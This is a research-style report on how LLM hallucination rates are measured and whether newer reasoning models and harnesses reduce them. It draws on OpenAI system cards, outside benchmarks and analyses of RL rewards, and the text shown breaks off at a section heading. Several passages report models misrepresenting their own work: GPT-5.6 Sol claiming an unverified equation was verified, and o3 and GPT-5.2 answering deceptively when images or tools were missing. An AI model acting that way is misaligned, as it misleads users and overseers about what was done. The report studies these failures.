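# Do reasoning models and filtering harnesses reduce AI hallucination? The evidence across model generations

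## What hallucination rates measure, and what reasoning models and harnesses are

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if it is false or if the source it should be based on doesn't support it. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, gives an example. OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at the company. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, and also gave wrong answers when asked for Kalai's birthday.

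Developers and researchers say hallucination may be falling because of newer generations of models, training that makes a model reason before it answers, and software that checks or filters the output. Others say that reasoning training increases hallucination, or that measured rates are falling mostly because models answer fewer questions. Much of this disagreement is about how to measure hallucination.

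OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the company's tests of gpt-5-thinking at its release in August 2025. The model's hallucination rate was 40% on short factual questions without web access. On long answers with web access, it was 1% or less, according to the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On prompts typical of ChatGPT users, 4.8% of responses contained at least one major factual error, according to a second chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. These figures can all be right because they count different things under different conditions. A claim that hallucination "fell by half" therefore means little unless it also states which test was used and what the rate is a percentage of.

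### False, unsupported, or something else

Sometimes "hallucination" means a false statement about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, uses the word in this sense for plausible falsehoods, which it treats as a special case of the errors that language models make.

Hallucination can also mean a statement that a given source does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of summarizing an article that reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One summary says the agency rejected the vaccine, which contradicts the article. Another adds that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which is true but still counts as a hallucination because nothing in the article supports it. *Hallucination Across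 the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the check against the world "factuality" and the check against the supplied evidence "source faithfulness".

Some researchers would reserve the word "hallucination" for unsupported statements. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays the reasoning that judging truth requires an outside authority, while judging support requires only the evidence the model should have used. On this view, a model that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source is wrong but not hallucinating, though its answer can still mislead someone who acts on it.

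Citations can fail in both ways. A fabricated citation makes a false claim about the world because it refers to a work, court case or web page that does not exist. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not contain the claim attributed to it.

A model can also abstain, for example by saying that it does not know the answer. Most people would not call this hallucination, but the research literature often fails to separate the two. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The paper also divides confident errors into two kinds by rephrasing the question. An error is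 a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly under some rewording that adds no hints, and a "confabulation" if no rewording works. The first term refers to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the ark. When the paper re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, they worked far better on semantic illusions, and confabulations were hard to correct even with outside information. An average hallucination rate can therefore fall without a drop in confabulations.

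Reasoning errors are closely related to hallucinations. A model that recalls two dates correctly but subtracts them wrongly has stated a falsehood without inventing a fact. Yu and colleagues distinguish unsupported premises from invalid inferences because the first need evidence and the second need a corrected step. Researchers can't distinguish the two by grading only the final answer. They also differ on which errors count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues include a model's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which many would call a computational error.

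A false statement is not necessarily deceptive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it. Yu and colleagues likewise ask for evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, which a wrong answer alone does not provide. Developers' reports are less strict. OpenAI's system cards give hallucination and deception separate headings, as recently as October 2026 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). But its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, lists "fabricating facts or citations" among the categories of deception, so an invented reference could be reported under either heading.

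### How a reasoning model differs from a standard one

A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model generates intermediate text first. Asked which of two novelists was born first, a standard model gives a name. A reasoning model might write down a birth year for each novelist, compare them, and recheck a doubtful one before giving the name. An instruction to think step by step can get similar text from a standard model without changing the model, whereas reasoning training changes its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output.

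Developers do this in several ways, which *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups into three. For flagship models, they usually fine-tune on long worked examples and then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Some developers skip the worked examples and go straight to RL. Others skip RL and train a smaller model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The training problems are mainly in mathematics, logic and coding, where a program can verify the answer. Rewarding a model for solving equations does not directly train it to recall an obscure birthday, so it was not obvious that the benefit would carry over to factual accuracy.

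A product such as GPT-5 can have several hallucination rates on the same test, depending on its settings and which model answers. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation they use before answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual test from the firm Artificial Analysis, therefore lists GPT-5 at "high" and at "minimal" as separate entries. A product name can also cover more than one model. At its release, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a fast standard model and a slower reasoning model, with a router choosing between them. On the same short questions, the fast model was wrong 47% of the time and the reasoning model 40%.

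### What a harness adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains. It cannot open a web page or look up a journal article. The harness is the software that lets it do these things. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as every piece of code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model.

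Suppose a user asks for recent studies of a drug. The harness passes the question to the model along with a list of available tools. The model responds with a search request in a format the harness recognizes. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. This loop repeats until the model produces a draft, which the harness may return immediately or check first. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes a verifier that tests whether the task was accomplished instead of relying on the model's report. A citation checker, for example, looks up each reference and, in some designs, compares the source with the claim.

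The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight, because it compares one completed task with six and the tasks did not test factual accuracy. Still, a hallucination rate for a chatbot with search measures the model and its harness together. Their effects are also hard to separate because developers now train leading models using particular harnesses.

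### Wrong answers as a share of what?

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, selected to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-4. Each response is right, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI published the share of responses in each category for two small reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, both without web access. Both models are far from current, but few developers publish all three shares, which are enough to calculate the hallucination rate in every commonly used way.

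| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |

Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user who asks a question will get a false answer. As a share of attempted questions, they measure how likely a given answer is to be false. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they measure how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of not answering. In those cases, o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini did so a third of the time.

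The newer model's hallucination rate is about a third of the older one's as a share of all questions, or of questions not answered correctly. As a share of attempted answers, the rate fell much less, and more than half of the newer model's answers are still wrong. The newer model also got slightly fewer questions right. It differs from the older one mostly in answering less often. Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to answer rather than abstain to tests that reward guessing.

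Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's table, the smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered 31% of all questions wrong and 11% right, while the full-size gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrong and 55% right. The models abstained on the remaining 58% and 5%, respectively. The small model therefore has the lower error rate across all questions but the higher one across the questions it attempted, at 74% against 42%.

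All of these quantities are called the "hallucination rate". In this table, OpenAI uses the term for wrong answers divided by all questions, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of eleven models on multiple-choice questions. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. They report a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. The model answered 39% of questions correctly, so the 81% applies to the other 61%, and the model answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The rate also depends on the instructions, and Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident.

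### Claims and responses

A tester can report the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain a false claim. If each claim has probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per claim, that probability is about 18% for 20 claims and nearly 40% for 50. A model that writes longer answers can therefore have a higher error rate per response even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

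Real errors are not independent. With the same 20 claims per response and the same 1% error rate per claim, the share of responses with an error could be as low as 1%, if every claim in those responses were wrong, or as high as 20%, if no response had more than one error.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT prompts show how much the two measures can differ. For o3, the reasoning model that preceded gpt-5-thinking, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. An average o3 response had 7.7 correct claims, or nearly nine claims in total. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported figure is much lower partly because it excludes minor errors, which the claim rate includes, and probably also because errors cluster. The choice of measure also affects the size of an improvement. The rate for gpt-5-thinking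 was 65% lower than o3's by claims and 78% lower by responses.

These percentages also depend on the grader, which is another language model with web access. When OpenAI had people assess the same claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, a grader that disagrees with people on a quarter of claims can measure rates of a few percent only roughly, so comparisons between models under the same grader are safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

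### The main kinds of test

Short factual questions, as in SimpleQA or the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, have one correct answer each and usually test what a model can recall without tools. Tests of long answers, such as LongFact and FActScore, split a biography or an explanation into separate claims and check each one. For the GPT-5 card, o3 listed the claims and then looked them up on the web in batches of ten. Tests based on a supplied document check whether a summary or answer stays within that document, so a true statement can fail if the document doesn't support it. In one such test, RAGTruth, annotators marked the hallucinated words. Citation tests check whether each reference exists, and stricter ones also check whether it supports the sentence it is attached to, since a real paper can be cited for a claim it doesn't make.

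## The case that each model generation makes fewer false claims

The best evidence that newer models hallucinate less comes from developers' system cards, above all OpenAI's. OpenAI can test its models on real ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders do not have. Since GPT-5, most of its cards have reported fewer factual errors than the previous model made. But the company chooses the prompts, the grader and the model to compare against, and it has changed all three from card to card.

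### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse the web well and to make fewer errors from memory, because ChatGPT has web access by default but many developers use the models without it. OpenAI's main test, in August 2025, used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, with its predecessor, GPT-4o, a standard model. The first three rows below come from an OpenAI chart, and the last row is calculated from them.

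| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a major or minor error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Incorrect claims per response (calculated) | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

A model can lower its error rate just by making fewer claims. The GPT-5 models did make slightly fewer, but this explains little of the gain. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims and 70% fewer incorrect ones than o3, and gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims and 38% fewer incorrect ones than GPT-4o.

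The reasoning model's rate of false claims fell by 65%, against 26% for gpt-5-main. Both reductions started from nearly the same rate, since o3 was hardly more accurate than GPT-4o on these prompts.

### How much of the gain remains without browsing

OpenAI also tested the models on public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. LongFact has two sets of questions written by a language model, one asking for detailed answers about broad concepts and the other about specific objects such as people and places. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI reports that, with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims wrong across these three sets, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% for o3.

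OpenAI then repeated the test with browsing off. The first three rows of this table come from OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The last row gives results on SimpleQA's short questions, also without web access.

| Wrong, without browsing | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts (share of claims) | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
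| LongFact, objects (share of claims) | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies (share of claims) | 3.7% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| SimpleQA (share of all questions) | 40% | 46% | 47% | 52% |

The full gain over o3 remains on long answers, where o3 made five to seven times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking, with or without browsing. o3 also graded this test, so any bias in favor of its own answers would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

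The GPT-5 models show little of this gain over GPT-4o. GPT-4o had slightly lower error rates than gpt-5-thinking on both kinds of LongFact question and a higher rate only on biographies. The newer fast model, gpt-5-main, was no better than GPT-4o on questions about objects and worse on biographies. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which reprints part of a *Nature* article, makes the same point about objects. o3 did unusually badly, and it had also done worse than its predecessor on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. Much of the generation's apparent progress on long answers from memory was therefore a recovery from o3's decline.

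The improvement on SimpleQA was small. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong answers fell by six percentage points, but the share of right answers rose by only one, from 54% to 55%. The other five points came from gpt-5-thinking declining to answer more questions than o3 did. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the results reveal little about everyday use, but they do show that GPT-5 had not learned many more obscure facts than o3.

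Citations from memory improved more but remained unreliable. According to Akari Asai, an AI researcher quoted in the *Nature* article, GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. It still got 39% of its citations wrong.

### GPT-5.2 and why the cards do not form one series

The GPT-5.2 card, from December 2025, describes nearly the same test. OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access, and reported the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with a major error. It ran the test with and without browsing. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, as "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better".

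The values in the card's charts have spread mainly through secondary reports. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* gives rates that match the card's test with browsing. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats a second set of figures from the news site Mashable, apparently for the same test without browsing.

| As reported from the GPT-5.2 card | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
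|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, browsing | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| "Average hallucination rate", no browsing | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The last row is probably also measured per response, because Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* reports that web access lowers GPT-5.2's rate from 10.9% to 5.8%, which is the response-level figure.

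GPT-5's system card reported that its reasoning model had an error in 4.5% of claims and a major error in 4.8% of responses. Four months later, the reported figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. A change in the model's accuracy is unlikely to explain why the first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by half. At about 7.5 claims per response, the original figures mean 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, with a major error in fewer than five of those responses. At the same number of claims per response, the later figures would mean only about eight incorrect claims per 100 responses, with a major error in seven of them. Nearly every error would have to be major and the only one in its response. More likely, OpenAI changed how the grader divided responses into claims or what it counted as major, or the new prompts led to much longer answers. OpenAI also notes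 that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch.

Within the later card, hallucination fell by about a fifth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.2's 5.8% from that card with the 4.8% in GPT-5's own card would wrongly suggest an increase. Only comparisons within a card are safe, and even those need care. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, states that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort and with search on. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the underlying figures as 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2, so the announcement and the card reportedly differ slightly on GPT-5.2. The 30% also depends on using GPT-5.1 as the baseline. With browsing, GPT-5.1 was reportedly worse than GPT-5,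 so part of GPT-5.2's improvement again made up for the previous model's higher error rate.

Browsing reduced errors more than the two updates combined. GPT-5.2 without browsing reportedly made errors in 10.9% of responses, compared with 7.3% for the older GPT-5 with browsing.

The card's most favorable result is that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. OpenAI used a language model to pick out the prompts in each area. The rate is presumably a share of claims, since the share of responses with a major error was several times higher overall.

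### Tests on conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI switched to harder test prompts. It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new models respond to them. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI measures both whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent ordinary traffic. Readers can therefore use the results to rank models, but not to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

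In the July result, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

A month later OpenAI reported a far larger gain for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, uses three sets of prompts:

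- ChatGPT prompts that call for many facts
- conversations that users had flagged for errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

A grading model with web access checked the responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the share of responses with at least one error was about 68% lower.

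The choice of baseline probably explains part of the difference between July and August. In July OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, another reasoning model. In August it compared the update with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model that the update replaced in ChatGPT. The August card's safety tests used the models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for most ChatGPT use, so the 60% figure applies to quick answers and may not hold at higher reasoning effort. Free users moved to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Sol. Luna's error rates were over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

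According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Combining the high-stakes reductions for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest a total fall of about 80%, assuming both tests used the same prompts and grader. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards for another group of tests because graders and datasets change, and the history of GPT-5's figures suggests the same caution here.

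OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses the flagged conversations again. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the errors that users had reported. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model has the least time to check its answers. An appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reports similar improvements over their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI's card for the October update of those two models also includes the test. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, so the September results no longer describe its newest models.

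Flagged conversations contain mistakes that real people noticed and reported, but choosing prompts by past failure can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made only of questions that the older model got wrong, the older model would fail nearly every time and the newer one only 20% of the time, though they are equally accurate. How much this affects OpenAI's results depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI specifies only "prior models". The test exaggerates the gain if many of the errors came from the immediate predecessor, but it is fair if most came from models older than both of those being compared. The count of all errors in a response should be less affected than the count of repeated errors, because a new response can contain new errors.

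Shorter answers can also improve a model's results in the July and September cards, because the main measure is whether a response contains any error. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench, a test of health advice, were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Luna's were about 35% shorter. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, shortening a ten-claim response by 45% lowers its chance of containing an error from 40% to about 25%. If Sol and Luna shortened their answers to the flagged conversations by as much, this could account for a good part of their improvement. It would not explain Astra's improvement, because Astra's answers on HealthBench were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's result is therefore stronger evidence of fewer false claims than the other GPT-6 results. With their shorter answers, the smaller models also covered fewer of the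 details that HealthBench checks for and scored lower on two of its four versions.

### False claims about the model's own work

Some false claims are about what the model has just done or seen. It may describe a missing image when asked about it, or present an answer as the result of a search that failed. OpenAI classifies these cases as deception but also describes the model as hallucinating an answer, and to users they look much like other fabrications.

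GPT-5 did far better than o3 in OpenAI's tests of deception. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts, it classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. When the browsing tool returned errors, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so the tests were similar to its training.

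A model can improve on the mix of requests it usually gets while becoming much worse at one kind, as GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI estimated that in real ChatGPT traffic GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1, in a category that includes invented facts and citations along with false reports of tool use. But when an image was missing and the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model putting the format ahead of the option to decline. That cannot be the full explanation, because with looser formats the rate was still 54%, against 34.1%. Deception also rose from 17.6% to 25.6% in coding tasks designed to be impossible, although OpenAI considered some of the new failures benign.

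GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results too. To forecast its behavior, OpenAI had it write a new final reply in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then used another model to label the results. OpenAI sampled the conversations evenly from users who allow such use, so this test is closer to everyday conditions than the flagged prompts are. OpenAI forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work. It apparently also forecast more fabricated facts, but did not consider this a serious risk because the overall rate was very low and the labels in this category were less precise. In OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes fabricated research results. In one case, it updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not been.

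GPT-6 Astra reversed some of this. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that a search tool it needed was unavailable ten times as often as Astra did. Sol also misreported its work four times as often in coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also reports progress. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, states that this model, which is no longer Anthropic's newest, had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and for "input hallucinations", which concern the material given to the model. It also counts calibration as part of honesty, so a model should express suitable uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. A Claude model can therefore improve by guessing less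 as well as by knowing more. Mythos Preview's results make it less likely that the decline in false claims is only a result of OpenAI's choice of tests.

### What outside tests find

Outside tests have found much higher error rates than OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2, which was below 1% on the five subjects OpenAI chose. On December 11, 2025, the same day as the GPT-5.2 card, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published the FACTS Leaderboard, a group of factual accuracy tests. Even the best models got facts wrong roughly one time in three, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of the paper.

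Several differences help explain the gap. OpenAI's figure probably counts claims, many of them easy background statements in a long answer, whereas a test question usually asks for one hard fact. OpenAI also took its prompts from ordinary use, where people often ask about well-documented topics, and its model could browse. If the FACTS figure includes questions that models declined to answer, the share of false answers is below a third. Both figures can be right, but someone with a difficult question should expect a rate closer to Google's.

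The difficulty of the questions, the length of the conversation and the strictness of the grader can together change a hallucination rate by a factor of dozens, far more than any new model generation has. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, even with web search, hallucinated in 38.2% of cases on HalluHard, a test built from difficult questions in law, research, medicine and programming. A version of the same model scored below 1% on legal prompts from ChatGPT.

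For its summarization leaderboard, the company Vectara gives each model a set of documents to summarize, and a detection model called HHEM checks whether each document supports its summary. A model needs no knowledge of the world to do well. *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a comparison by the software company CodingFleet, lists hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

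These figures do not show steady improvement, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.5, which is newer and larger. OpenAI, however, found that larger models tended to make fewer errors on flagged conversations. Both results are plausible, because a large model's extra knowledge helps it recall facts but also gives it more to add to a summary that the document does not contain. A lower rate of false claims in ChatGPT therefore does not guarantee more faithful summaries. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to long-term trends, because Vectara has replaced its documents and rates on the old and new sets cannot be compared.

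Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (December 2026) tests whether a model answers the same easy question correctly every time. This matters to anyone who relies on a model repeatedly, since even a 1% chance of error per answer makes at least one error likely over many answers. OpenAI's cards give averages over many prompts, which don't show whether a model always fails on a few questions or occasionally fails on all of them.

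Both the cards and the outside tests show fewer hallucinations with web access. Search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, from around 60% to around 30%, and browsing reportedly had a similar effect for GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT prompts. The two sources differ mainly in how common they show errors to be. The outside figures are weaker evidence of change over time, because FACTS and HalluHard each compared models at a single time and Vectara's ranking mixes models of different sizes. The claim that errors have become rarer from one generation to the next still rests largely on the developers' own comparisons. OpenAI's show a general decline, with setbacks at o3, GPT-5.1 and, on missing images, GPT-5.2.

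## The case that training models to reason increases fabrication

The setback with o3 raised the suspicion that reasoning training itself increases fabrication. OpenAI (2025) reported in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini that both models gave more false answers than o1, its earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. Several later studies start from this result. The card gives the shares of right and wrong answers. The remaining rows of the table follow from these if both are shares of all questions, as the totals suggest.

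| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: no answer (calculated) | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: wrong, as a share of attempted questions (calculated) | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It explained o3's result differently, saying that the model makes more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause.

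Making more claims accounts for o3's larger number of errors, but not for why it stopped declining questions it was likely to get wrong. o3 attempted 92% of the PersonQA questions, compared with 63% for o1. Its share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. On SimpleQA, o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, which left o3 little room to attempt more, and the gap in errors between the models was smaller.

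The result is also weak evidence against reasoning training because o1 is a reasoning model too. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives PersonQA rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, both standard models. By those figures, o1 hallucinated less than either, and o3 slightly more than GPT-4o. The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* concludes that reasoning is "probably not" the culprit, since GPT-4o also came to decline fewer questions and give more false answers. It attributes the problem to overconfidence from some other part of OpenAI's training. GPT-5 later did better than o3, and OpenAI no longer has o3 or o4-mini in production. To test whether reasoning training increases fabrication, researchers have to compare a reasoning model with a standard model that is otherwise as similar as possible.

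### How rewarding correct answers could encourage invention

In the simplest form of reasoning RL, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. "I don't know" counts as incorrect and gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, so guessing never lowers the model's reward and sometimes raises it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, shows how this affects training. The model attempts the same problem several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of every word in that attempt. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25, and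 the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7. All the others get about −0.6, so training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a confident falsehood.

The same calculation does not check intermediate claims. If an attempt reaches the correct answer but includes an invented fact, training reinforces both. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, than in questions about people, where a model can easily reach the right name through made-up details.

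*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) proposes rewarding models for abstaining when a problem has no answer. Training includes unanswerable problems, on which "I don't know" receives a reward of 1 and any substantive answer receives 0. On answerable problems, a refusal still gets 0, so the model does better by guessing when it can't find the solution.

Li and Ng (2025) analyze the 0-or-1 reward mathematically in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, and identify three problems. One is unstable training. RL uses sampled attempts to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the model answers a question *x* correctly with probability *p*, a correct attempt contributes ∇log π(*y*\*|*x*), where π(*y*\*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and an incorrect attempt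 contributes nothing. The variance of the estimate is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)‖∇log π(*y*\*|*x*)‖², which Li and Ng call extremely high when *p* is small. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) actually shrinks as *p* approaches 0, but the variance relative to the square of the average, (1 − *p*)/*p*, grows. This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. On hard questions, the model therefore learns nothing from most attempts and occasionally makes an update much larger than average.

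Li and Ng also argue that the extra randomness needed to find rare correct answers makes hallucinated outputs more likely. The model has to keep trying outputs whose correctness is unknown, giving each at least some small probability ε. This keeps its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs, above a minimum.

Training can also get stuck in what Li and Ng call a spurious local optimum. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its reward is always 0. The gradient is then also 0, so training does not correct the error, however confident the model is.

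These arguments explain why RL might fail to correct errors on questions that the model rarely gets right, but they do not prove that RL adds errors. A model stuck on a wrong answer may have been giving it before training began, and the argument about entropy assumes a minimum level of exploration instead of deriving it from the reward. The analysis also does not cover how training on mathematics affects answers to questions about the world, which matters most here and has to be tested by experiment.

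### Reasoning models and their standard counterparts

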